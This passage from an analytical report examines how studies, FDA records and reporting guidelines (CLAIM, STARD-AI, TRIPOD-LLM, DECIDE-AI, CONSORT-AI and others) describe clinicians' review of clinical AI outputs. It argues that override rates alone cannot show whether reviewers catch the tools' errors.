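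In a fifth study, Gencer (2024) tested ChatGPT's answers about lung cancer. The only measures listed for it are nine readability formulas, all of which a computer can calculate from features such as word and sentence length. One of the two studies that Zhong and colleagues did not count tested how accurately GPT-4 extracted results from the abstracts of clinical trials. That test needed correct answers for comparison, which people presumably supplied. The 93% is therefore doubtful even as a measure of how many studies involved people.

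The measures listed for the 28 studies do not include how often clinicians overrode the AI or how many AI errors they caught in practice. Three studies recorded time, but they seem to have timed the task itself rather than a clinician's check of the result.

This isn't necessarily a fault in the studies. Zhong and colleagues note that most of the evidence comes from retrospective analyses or small studies at one centre. In a retrospective study, a reviewer can't change a patient's care. Rating a chatbot's answers before patients rely on them is also sensible. But the 93% isn't evidence that clinicians oversee these tools in use.

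### Before and after launch

*Inclusion of Clinicians in the Development and Evaluation of Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Tulk Jesso, Kelliher and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 45 articles, 24 of which described the design of a new tool. In 19 of those 24, developers mostly consulted clinicians late in the process. In the other five, they sought clinicians' views throughout. When a sepsis alarm is nearly finished, a nurse can still ask for it to be quieter, but it is late to explain that the ward needed something else.

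Consultation lets clinicians influence the tool but doesn't give them control over its output for a particular patient. It can still affect oversight, because clinicians may know better than developers what they need to see to check a result. Fifteen of the 45 articles reported on clinicians' trust in AI, which is a poor measure of how carefully they checked it.

Tulk Jesso and colleagues included only articles that reported clinicians' opinions, so their counts can't show how many developers never asked for any. They also excluded the studies that would have come closest to measuring review, those in which clinicians took part only to test a system's performance.

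*Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (2026) is a systematic review of what clinicians do once an AI tool is in use. It distinguishes human involvement before deployment, such as annotation, from involvement afterwards, such as reviewing outputs, changing them or giving feedback. Earlier research focused on the period before deployment, partly because hospitals have only recently begun using these tools widely. For example, one earlier review of medical imaging dealt mainly with prototypes that had hardly reached clinics.

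The search for studies of involvement after deployment covered 2020 to July 2025 and produced 3,466 records. The reviewers assessed 1,630 articles in full and kept 15. Other studies may also have reported clinician oversight, but the criteria also concerned systems that adapt after launch and explanations that users can interact with. A study in which radiologists simply accepted or rejected outputs might not have qualified.

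It can even be hard to tell clinician involvement before deployment from involvement after it. The review lists pathologists who detect and correct a program's errors in breast cancer diagnosis under involvement before deployment, but in a working laboratory the same activity would be clinical review.

According to *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare*, most existing work on deployed tools concerns simple overrides or corrections that developers use to retrain the model. The paper proposes three ways for clinicians to guide a tool without retraining it: adjusting an output before anyone acts on it, changing the information that goes in, or changing selected settings inside the model. Counting overrides can miss changes to the information that goes in. For example, if a tool rates a patient as high-risk because someone typed the wrong blood pressure, a nurse who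 corrects the entry gets a new, lower rating, and the hospital's log may show no override.

### Much advice on monitoring, few examples

Two reviews by one team cover what happens after developers build a model. In the more direct review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026. They found 1,214 records, assessed 153 articles in full and kept 18. Of the 135 they rejected at that stage, 36 contained no original data and 34 covered only model development or internal testing.

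Only some of the 18 studies examined tools that were guiding patients' care. Others ran a tool silently, tested methods of detecting a decline in accuracy, or described how hospitals organise committees and training. Evidence from live use came mostly from rich countries and disproportionately from radiology. None of the studies was a prospective trial comparing monitoring methods.

The few detailed accounts show that studies can report oversight well. Thomas and colleagues (2023) described a staged launch in which consultants read cases a second time. The team tracked patients who came back, looked for the root causes of errors and compared versions of the software. Rohren and colleagues (2025) used radiology reports to monitor a program, adjudicated its results and documented one probable case of automation bias. In a study of brain MRI scans, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported that a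 language model improved readers' average performance but also led to some wrong changes of diagnosis, which the average alone would have hidden.

El Arab and colleagues also describe what conclusions each kind of study can support. A study of a hospital's AI committee, for example, can show what makes monitoring easier but does not establish that the committee makes patients safer. Papers often cite such studies together with silent trials and live monitoring as evidence on "clinical AI evaluation", which makes it look as if there is more evidence on oversight than there is.

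The team's other review, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), covers 25 earlier reviews. These consistently recommended monitoring after launch but had few mature examples to draw on. One of the 25 analysed frameworks for introducing AI into clinics and found that 84% included planning, 60% included evaluation, and only 24% dealt with improving a tool after launch.

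Another of the 25, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024), found 39 sources on monitoring. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews and another third were simulations. El Arab and colleagues report that only nine of the 39 described monitoring methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Three dealt with monitoring for fairness between groups of patients, and one of those described clinical use.

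The most common measures Andersen and colleagues found were traditional ones such as sensitivity and specificity. A hospital could track both for its AI tool without learning whether its clinicians catch the tool's mistakes.

El Arab and colleagues warn that the 25 reviews, which recommend the same thing, may repeat one another because many cite the same influential frameworks and policy documents. The team's two reviews also share some sources, so they do not independently confirm each other. Their shared finding, that there is more advice than evidence from practice to support it, is still plausible, since a search for such evidence found only 18 studies of several kinds.

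### What FDA records disclose

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025 had undergone testing on patient-centred outcomes. The team looked for registered trials and publications linked to each device. Rawan Abulibdeh also led the viewpoint in The Lancet that described current oversight as mostly symbolic.

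Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to registered trials. Twelve of the trials had results on the trial register, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three trials had a patient-centred main measure, meaning something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness, quality of life or the ability to carry out daily activities. Another 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or some other stand-in for benefit, and three measured processes such as work efficiency. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the registered trials.

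Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require an independent prospective trial, which is partly why there is a shortage of them.

The count of three is the number of devices that researchers tested in this way. It does not show that those three improved patients' health or that the other 1,354 failed to. The team found trial registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, some of which were not available in full, and did not systematically search for unregistered studies. The count could therefore have missed a trial that a manufacturer left out of its summary.

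Abulibdeh and colleagues did not systematically record how much physician oversight each device involves or whether it can act without a clinician, so their figures are evidence about outcomes rather than oversight. Trials that measure patient outcomes still matter to oversight because they can test the tool and its reviewers together, as the Swedish breast-screening trial did. Without such trials, a hospital may know how accurate a device is alone but not whether patients do better when the hospital's doctors use it.

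Basic facts about the supporting studies are often missing as well. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared from 1995 to 2023. Some study details were available for 368 devices (53.3%) and the sample size for 323 (46.7%). Six of the studies were randomised trials. El Arab and colleagues cite a separate review of 692 FDA documents, only 37% of which gave a sample size, so the share seems to depend on the documents or definitions that reviewers use. A public record that often omits how many patients a study included is unlikely to describe how closely clinicians checked the tool.

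### Eight details that are often missing

Several teams have counted how often papers describe their annotators. There seems to be no comparable count for clinicians who check outputs, only broad categories such as "human involvement". The table lists eight details that accounts of oversight often leave out.

| Missing detail | What readers cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Number and seniority of reviewers | Whether other staff could expect to do as well |
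| Share of outputs reviewed | How many outputs took effect without a check |
| Time per case | Whether reviewers could have examined the evidence |
| Information shown | Whether the error was visible, and whether reviewers saw the AI's answer first |
| Override rate | How often review changed an output |
| Whether overrides were right | Whether the changes helped patients or harmed them |
| Errors missed | How many wrong outputs reviewers accepted |
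| What changed as a result | Whether anyone fixed the cause of the errors |

Reviewers' seniority can make a large difference. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists coped much better with wrong AI suggestions than inexperienced ones did. A paper that states only that "radiologists reviewed the outputs" could be describing either group. The number of reviewers also matters, because a good result from one unusually careful specialist may not hold when someone else reviews the outputs.

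Reports can easily be vague about the share of outputs that clinicians review. "Clinicians review outputs" is true of a hospital that checks every result and of one that checks a single result each month. The account of Grow Therapy's AI coach omits this share, so readers can understand the company's method but not judge how much protection it offers.

An average review time can hide how briefly most cases were reviewed. Suppose reviewers spend ten seconds on each of nine cases and eight and a half minutes on the tenth. The average is one minute, which may sound adequate, but nine of the ten cases were barely examined. This could be sensible if those nine were easy, or dangerous if the reviewers slowed down only when the program displayed a warning. Readers can better judge which is more likely if a study reports the spread of times and how they relate to the difficulty of the cases. The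 number of outputs per shift is also useful. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* warns that a nominal human in the loop is not enough when clinicians face too many automatically generated recommendations.

A description of what doctors saw on screen can explain results that otherwise look like carelessness. If a doctor had the transcript next to a draft note and still missed an invented symptom, they may need more time. A doctor who missed it while checking the note from memory needs the transcript.

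Researchers can usually take the override rate from the software's log. But someone has to judge the disputed cases to determine whether the overrides were right, and examine the undisputed outputs to find missed errors. Few teams do this in working clinics. One exception is the Kenyan study, in which a panel of physicians traced harmful recommendations into patients' records.

Studies need to report what happened after reviewers found errors. Otherwise, a paper could present 200 corrections of a single unfixed fault as 200 successful overrides.

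### Two hospitals with the same override rate

An override rate is attractive because it is a single number that a computer can calculate. Suppose two hospitals use different AI tools, clinicians review 1,000 outputs at each hospital, and both hospitals report an override rate of 3%.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 25 | 120 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 24 | 20 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 6 | 10 |
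| Total overrides | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 1 | 100 |
| Errors after review | 7 | 110 |

Two hospitals could have the same override rate even if one had a good tool and attentive reviewers, while the other had a much worse tool and reviewers who caught only one error in six. A paper that reported only that rate would not show the difference.

The algebra shows why. With *e* (the AI's error rate), *d* (the share of errors caught) and *f* (the share of correct outputs wrongly changed) as before,

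override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

This single equation has three unknowns, so a rate of 3% could come from a low *e* and a high *d*, as in Hospital A, a high *e* and a low *d*, as in Hospital B, or many combinations in between. Measuring *e* accurately in the hospital's own patients would help, but the developer's published accuracy may not apply to them.

Checking only whether the overrides were right would miss the important difference between the hospitals, which is in the outputs their reviewers accepted. Reviewers at each hospital accepted 970 outputs, of which 1 was wrong in Hospital A and 100 were wrong in Hospital B. The overrides were right in 24 of 30 cases (80%) in Hospital A and 20 of 30 (67%) in Hospital B, but with so few cases, that gap could easily be due to chance.

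A fairly small audit would reveal this. If a second clinician re-read 50 randomly chosen cases in which Hospital B had accepted the AI's output, the sample would contain about five errors on average, and the chance that it contained none would be under 1%. At Hospital A, the chance of finding none would be about 95%. The second clinician would have to be good at the task and should not see the AI's answer or the first reviewer's decision. Otherwise, the audit might repeat the same mistakes.

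The rate also depends on whether a hospital divides by all outputs or only by those that clinicians opened. If clinicians at a third hospital opened 100 of 1,000 outputs and changed 30 of them, the hospital could accurately report a rate of either 3% or 30%.

For tools that write text, researchers must also decide what counts as an override. If a study counts every edit, correcting a comma counts the same as deleting an allergy the tool made up, and the override rate may mostly reflect doctors' style preferences. Counting only rejected drafts would miss the deleted allergy, because the doctor edited that draft rather than rejecting it.

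Changes in these rates over time are just as ambiguous. The UK team that tested a monitoring service found this when its readers' acceptance rate rose. If an override rate falls from 3% to 1% after a software update, the tool may have improved or the reviewers may have become less careful.

### Unreported or absent?

A paper that does not describe clinician oversight may come from a hospital that has plenty of it. Researchers in the UK, where a human must sign off each radiology report, may not think to mention a step they take for granted. A hospital may also check its tools thoroughly without publishing anything about it, because its staff are busy treating patients and have little to gain from writing a paper.

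El Arab and colleagues included only peer-reviewed articles in their count of 18. They did not systematically search regulators' databases, vendors' documents or hospitals' own reports, so they may have missed routine monitoring recorded there. Abulibdeh and colleagues caution that missing published evidence does not necessarily mean that regulatory oversight is deficient. The FDA requires manufacturers to report certain problems and keeps a database of adverse events. But Abulibdeh and colleagues object that, without published results on outcomes, clinicians and patients cannot judge for themselves whether a device improves care.

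Sometimes, however, the oversight is missing, as it partly was when George Eliot Hospital introduced its fracture-detection tool. A study by Hwang and colleagues (2026), cited by El Arab and colleagues, found that hospitals differed substantially in the evaluation and monitoring they reported. Some hospitals that publish nothing may lack good arrangements, not just the time to describe them.

A paper can also describe oversight that barely happens. "A physician reviews every output" may be a statement of the hospital's policy rather than of what anyone observed in a busy clinic. A log of how many outputs physicians opened, and for how long, would be better evidence, although opening an output doesn't prove that a physician checked it carefully.

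For a firmer answer, a hospital considering the same tool can ask current users for their records. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, a narrative review, recommends recording the system and its version, the clinically relevant input and output, any departure from normal practice that matters for safety, and, when an output materially affects care, the clinician's interpretation of it. The aim is to let someone reconstruct what happened without making doctors document everything in self-defence. The review also recommends monitoring overrides and near misses, in which an error nearly reached a patient. But no log can list errors that everyone overlooked, so the hospital should also ask whether anyone has re-read a sample of the outputs that clinicians accepted.

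## What do reporting guidelines require?

Authors are more likely to describe how clinicians checked a tool if the journal expects them to. Many journals refer authors to a reporting guideline, usually a checklist on which authors note the page where each item appears. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Dentomaxillofacial Radiology* (2026), a guide for researchers who study images of the teeth and jaws, warns that these guidelines serve different purposes and are not interchangeable.

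### Which guideline fits which study

Suppose the company behind the invented chest X-ray tool publishes a paper at every stage. The first paper describes how the company built the tool and tested it on stored films, which the CLAIM guideline covers. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) sets out the current version, which has 44 items. A panel of 72 doctors, AI scientists, journal editors and statisticians helped settle the items in two rounds of surveys.

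STARD-AI also applies if the paper mainly measures how accurately the tool diagnoses disease. The guideline dates from September 2025 and covers diagnostic AI in general, not only imaging, according to the EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) covers models that estimate whether a patient has a condition or will develop one, such as a lung cancer risk score. It is mainly meant for models that do not generate text. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) extends it to language models, so TRIPOD-LLM would suit a version of the tool that drafts X-ray reports.

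DECIDE-AI (2022) is the guideline for small studies in which clinicians first use an AI tool on patients. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (2025) reproduces its checklist, which has 17 items specific to AI and ten general ones. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and its companion, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols. Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues published both in 2020.

The Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART) is for studies of health advice from chatbots. *From Divergent Guidelines to Delphi-Ready Items* (2026), which uses CHART for a different purpose, lists CHART's main topics as model identifiers, intended use, prompts, performance evaluation, human oversight and limitations.

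### What each one covers

The table shows what authors have to report under each guideline about the two kinds of human in the loop.

| Guideline | People who label data or judge outcomes | People who use or check the tool |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM | Number, qualifications, instructions and training; variability between annotators; how the team resolved discrepancies | The tool's intended clinical role; analysis of cases it got wrong |
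| STARD-AI | Experience and background; whether they labelled during care or afterwards; whether they saw the tool's results | Intended user and expertise needed; error analysis, if done; whether anyone can audit stored outputs |
| TRIPOD+AI | Qualifications and demographics, where the outcome needs judgement; blinding | Intended users; for new models, what users must do and the expertise they need |
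| TRIPOD-LLM | Number and background; labelling rules with examples; share of data with more than one annotator; agreement | Level of autonomy or human oversight; expertise needed |
| DECIDE-AI | Outside its scope | Users' characteristics and training; how the output contributes to decisions; agreement with the tool; changes of mind; errors |
| CONSORT-AI | Outside its scope | Expertise needed; the form of the output; how it contributes to decisions; error analysis |
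| CHART | How the study evaluated the chatbot | Human oversight |

CLAIM is the most thorough on annotation. Authors should supply the annotators' instructions and, for subjective grades such as "mild" or "severe", an atlas of examples. They also have to disclose whether software extracted the labels from written reports, which would alert readers to labels made by the kind of keyword program that mislabelled many CheXpert films. On disagreement, authors should describe how they measured variability, reduced it, "and/or" resolved discrepancies, so a paper that explains only how a senior reader broke ties could arguably satisfy this item without giving an agreement figure.

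TRIPOD-LLM is stricter and requires authors to report both the agreement between annotators and the proportion of each dataset that more than one person labelled. If the MammoExpert paper had reported that proportion, readers might have been able to work out what its kappa of 0.82 covered.

Alkhattab and Bokhary say that CLAIM, STARD-AI and TRIPOD+AI all cover the annotators' number, qualifications and variability, but the checklists' wording is narrower. STARD-AI lists experience and background, and TRIPOD+AI lists qualifications and demographic characteristics. A careful author might report the rest under STARD-AI's requirement to describe the reference standard in enough detail for others to replicate it, but could easily leave out how often the annotators disagreed.

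The guidelines for early research have much less about clinical review. CLAIM's item on failure analysis covers only the tool's mistakes, not whether anyone would have caught them. TRIPOD-LLM requires authors who evaluate a model to define its "level of autonomy/human oversight", but "a physician reviews every output" would probably satisfy the item.

DECIDE-AI has the most extensive requirements. Studies should describe the AI tool's users as a trial describes its patients, and report how often those users agreed with the tool and how often they changed their minds after seeing its output. These figures are close to an override rate and, like one, don't show whether the user or the tool was right.

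A company that follows the guidelines in order may therefore publish several papers before it has to describe how clinicians check the tool. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026), a review of head and neck cancer treatment, says that studies should document how clinicians review, override or act on a model's recommendations, rather than wait until the model has proved accurate.

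### Clinicians as users, but rarely as experts

*Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 frameworks for tools that use patient data to support clinical decisions. Twelve were reporting guidelines, and the others were guides to research methods or to appraising studies. Nine of the 32, including five of the reporting guidelines, made no recommendation about healthcare practitioners.

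The other 23 mostly treated practitioners as the tool's eventual users. Fewer treated them as experts who could help build it, for example by pointing out that a variable has little clinical value. None of the 32 suggested involving practitioners in data preparation, although nine gave other advice on that stage. Evans and colleagues consider this a missed opportunity, since staff know how their own hospital records diagnoses and how that differs from other hospitals.

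Only three of the frameworks covered surveillance after launch, and none suggested involving practitioners at that stage either. Evans and colleagues think clinicians could report concerns through a feedback button in the software, but worry about adding to the reports clinicians already have to file. Someone at the software company would also have to act on the feedback.

The review's best-known conclusion is probably that no reporting guideline required expert clinical input. This holds for the nine formal checklists in the sample, but it is less well supported for the three looser documents that the review also classes as reporting guidance. One of these comes from NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service in England, and the review itself reports that NICE requires evidence that professional experts in the field consider a technology useful and relevant.

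Evans and colleagues stopped searching in September 2024 and excluded guidance written for particular specialties, so the 32 do not include CLAIM, STARD-AI or TRIPOD-LLM, three of the most useful guidelines on annotation. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* found that 13 of 16 imaging documents covered the reference standard or annotation. One of them, the interventional radiology guideline iCARE, requires authors to state whether clinicians did the annotation and, if not, why.

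Reporting guidelines for imaging do cover experts' part in preparing data, but Evans and colleagues are mostly right that guidelines don't require experts. Under CLAIM, a team must disclose its annotators' qualifications, but the checklist sets no minimum, so a team that used first-year students would meet the item by reporting that.

### Checklists for narrower jobs

One checklist, CLEARR-AI, covers only annotation. Elfer, Gardecki and colleagues (2024) presented it in *Reproducible Reporting of the Collection and Evaluation of Annotations*. It applies to any medical image that a person has to interpret, whether developers use the labels for training or testing. Elfer and colleagues turned a workflow and quality checklist that other researchers had proposed for pathology into items that an outsider can assess, then tried them on their own pathology annotation project.

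CLEARR-AI would suit a paper that presents a new dataset, where the labels are the main product and a few lines about "experienced radiologists" are not enough. It has less standing than CLAIM. López Medina (2026), in *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies*, notes that the team used no formal consensus process and that CLEARR-AI is not an official extension of any main guideline. A small group can still write a good checklist, but journals may have less reason to require it.

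*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest exception to the conclusion of Evans and colleagues, and came out just after their review. It provides a 24-item checklist for studies in which a language model summarises medical text. Khoruzhaya and colleagues had reviewed 216 such studies and found that 211 did not refer to any reporting standard.

Many of these studies compare the model's summary with a reference summary. Authors should report how many annotators wrote the references, their credentials, how well they agreed and how they resolved disagreements. They should also report whether the annotators wrote from scratch or edited a model's draft, since editing a draft could introduce incorporation bias.

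When experts judge the model's summaries, the checklist requires at least two independent experts for each review, which goes beyond asking authors to disclose expert input. Authors must also describe how they hid which summaries came from the AI. Involving experts more widely, for instance in deciding what a summary must never omit, is optional. The two items under "safety" cover ethical approval and anonymised data, but not a clinician's check of a summary before someone relies on it.

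Khoruzhaya and colleagues finalized the checklist with 11 specialists, who had to agree unanimously after three rounds of face-to-face discussion. They chose meetings over anonymous surveys because the technical details needed live debate.

Orthopaedics also has a new guideline. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)* (2026) includes an item on whether the people who set the reference standard could see the AI's output, as they could in the Taiwanese study of mouth photographs.

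Even the newer guidelines give little coverage to monitoring AI tools after launch. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* concluded that no single imaging document fully covers development, validation, integration into clinical work and monitoring after launch. STARD-AI's item on stored, auditable outputs helps a little, because outputs can be reviewed later only if they have been kept. Coverage may be limited partly because reporting guidelines are written for studies, and most monitoring never becomes a study.

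### The principle that frameworks cover least

López Medina compared 46 documents, found in searches up to February 2026, with UNESCO's ten ethical principles for AI. Human oversight was covered least often, in 24.4% of the documents, compared with 70% for transparency and explainability and 71.1% for awareness and education. Authors therefore appear to get far more prompting to explain how a tool works than to explain who can overrule it.

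The 24.4% figure should be treated with some caution. The 46 "frameworks" include a systematic review of prediction models in primary care and an introduction to AI for dermatologists, neither of which is a framework in the ordinary sense. They also include CLEARR-AI, a checklist about labelling images, which has no obvious need for an item on overriding a tool. A count restricted to guidelines for studies of tools in use would probably give a higher figure and would certainly be more informative.

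### How closely do authors follow them?

*Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) compared trial reports with 14 items from CONSORT-AI. The table shows five of these items.

| CONSORT-AI item | Share of applicable reports that covered it |
|---|---|
| Intended use, in the title or abstract | 98.6% |
| How the output contributed to decisions | 51.5% |
| Analysis of performance errors | 36.5% |
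| Human-AI interaction | 33.8% |
| How the team handled poor-quality input data | 0% |

The item on human-AI interaction covers only whether people helped handle the input data and what expertise they needed, so a report could meet it without mentioning anyone who checked the output. The item on decisions is a better guide to oversight, and about half of the reports did not meet it. The guideline's timing doesn't explain these omissions, because CONSORT-AI was already two years old when ChatGPT appeared.

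Adherence to DECIDE-AI looks worse, although the evidence is limited. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* (2025) assessed six clinical evaluations, which reported a median of 3.5 of the 17 AI-specific items. One described the clinicians or other users of the system, and two measured how often users agreed with the system.

None of the six studies reported whether any errors had arisen from the AI's recommendations, from malfunctions or from users' own mistakes, so readers cannot tell whether there were no errors or nobody looked for them. Six studies are too few to represent the field, but early clinical studies are done largely to find such problems, and a team that looked and found none could have said so in one sentence.

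### One sentence, rewritten

Papers often describe clinical review in a single line, such as "all outputs were reviewed by an experienced clinician". The example below, which uses invented figures, shows how that line might be written so that a reader could judge the safeguard.

> From March to May, the tool analysed 2,000 chest X-rays. Four consultant radiologists, with 6 to 19 years' experience and two hours' training on the tool, reviewed every result before the referring doctor received it. They could see the film, earlier films and the referral letter, and could see the tool's result from the start. The median review took 40 seconds, and half of all reviews took between 25 and 70 seconds. The radiologists overrode 90 results (4.5%). Two other radiologists then read those 90 films without seeing the tool's results or the first reviewers' decisions. Their readings supported 72 of the overrides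 and contradicted 18. They also read a random 300 of the 1,910 films on which the reviewers had accepted the tool's result, and found that 6 of those results were wrong. Thirty-one of the overrides were for patients with pacemakers, so the hospital stopped using the tool for such patients.

A reader can now estimate what the original sentence left out. Six errors in 300 is 2%, which suggests about 38 wrong results among the 1,910 that the reviewers accepted. The tool therefore made roughly 72 + 38 = 110 errors. The reviewers caught 72 of them, or 65%, and wrongly changed 18 of about 1,890 correct results, or 1%. After review, about 38 + 18 = 56 errors remained, roughly half the original number.

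The estimate is rough because it depends on only six errors. The 95% confidence interval for the missed errors runs from about 18 to 82, so the reviewers may have caught between 47% and 80% of the tool's mistakes. A hospital could still use these figures. If its radiologists have 15 seconds per film and no access to earlier films, it should expect to do worse.

A team could write most of the rewritten passage with only a software log and a staff list. The second readings of 390 films take the most work, and some teams won't be able to do them. Such a team could write, "Nobody re-read the accepted results, so the number of missed errors is unknown," which is more informative than the word "experienced."

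### Would longer checklists improve oversight?

Adding all these details to CLAIM or TRIPOD-LLM would be easy, but it might only lead authors to complete more checklist items, without changing how clinicians check outputs.

Some authors seem to treat checklists as a formality. The European Society of Radiology's *Self-reporting with checklists in AI research on medical imaging* summarises a review of papers that cited CLAIM. Seventy of them (59%) mentioned adherence without providing any proof. When the reviewers checked authors' claims item by item, an average of 81% were correct.

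The length and number of reporting guidelines may make them harder to follow. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* (2026) lists the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. Chew and Ngiam (2026), in *Important Ethical, Technical, and Epidemiological Considerations in an AI Tool Production (ETEPAI)*, argue that developers who face many long and overlapping documents may overlook the most important practices. They condensed 30 of these documents into a new one, which may help the people who adopt it but gives everyone else one more document to consider.

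A more basic difficulty is that a complete report can describe poor practice. Alkhattab and Bokhary make this point about labels. A study can satisfy every item in the guidelines with a reference standard that is only another reading of the same image. The same applies to oversight, since a hospital whose reviewers catch one error in six could report that rate fully and accurately. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* warns that its checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots* (2026), a study of advice on mouth ulcers, used CHART but did not treat completing it as proof that its evaluation method was sound.

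A checklist is still useful when researchers leave blank the items they didn't report, because readers can quickly see what is missing without searching the whole paper. In a filled-in copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, from a study that analysed sound recordings, the researchers gave a location for most items but left several blank, including error analysis and whether outputs are available for audit.

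Checklists may also affect how researchers conduct their studies. Evans and colleagues observe that researchers who lack guidance on methods may use a reporting guideline instead, and worry that they may then neglect whatever it leaves out. But the same habit could also improve oversight. A team that knows it will have to report missed errors must arrange, before the study starts, for someone to re-read accepted outputs. An item on missed errors would therefore be more useful in SPIRIT-AI, the guideline for trial protocols, than in CONSORT-AI, which authors may not open until the trial is over.

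None of the adherence studies above tested whether a reporting item on oversight makes clinicians check more carefully, so this remains unproven. Unlike the legal duties of oversight described earlier, reporting guidelines also do not bind a hospital that never publishes.

The objection applies most strongly to items that authors can satisfy with a page number, and much less to items that require a numerical result. An example of the second kind is "How many accepted outputs did a second clinician re-read, and how many were wrong?" The answer takes one line, and a team that re-read none would have to write "none". The item would need to specify a random sample, because otherwise a team could choose the easy outputs.
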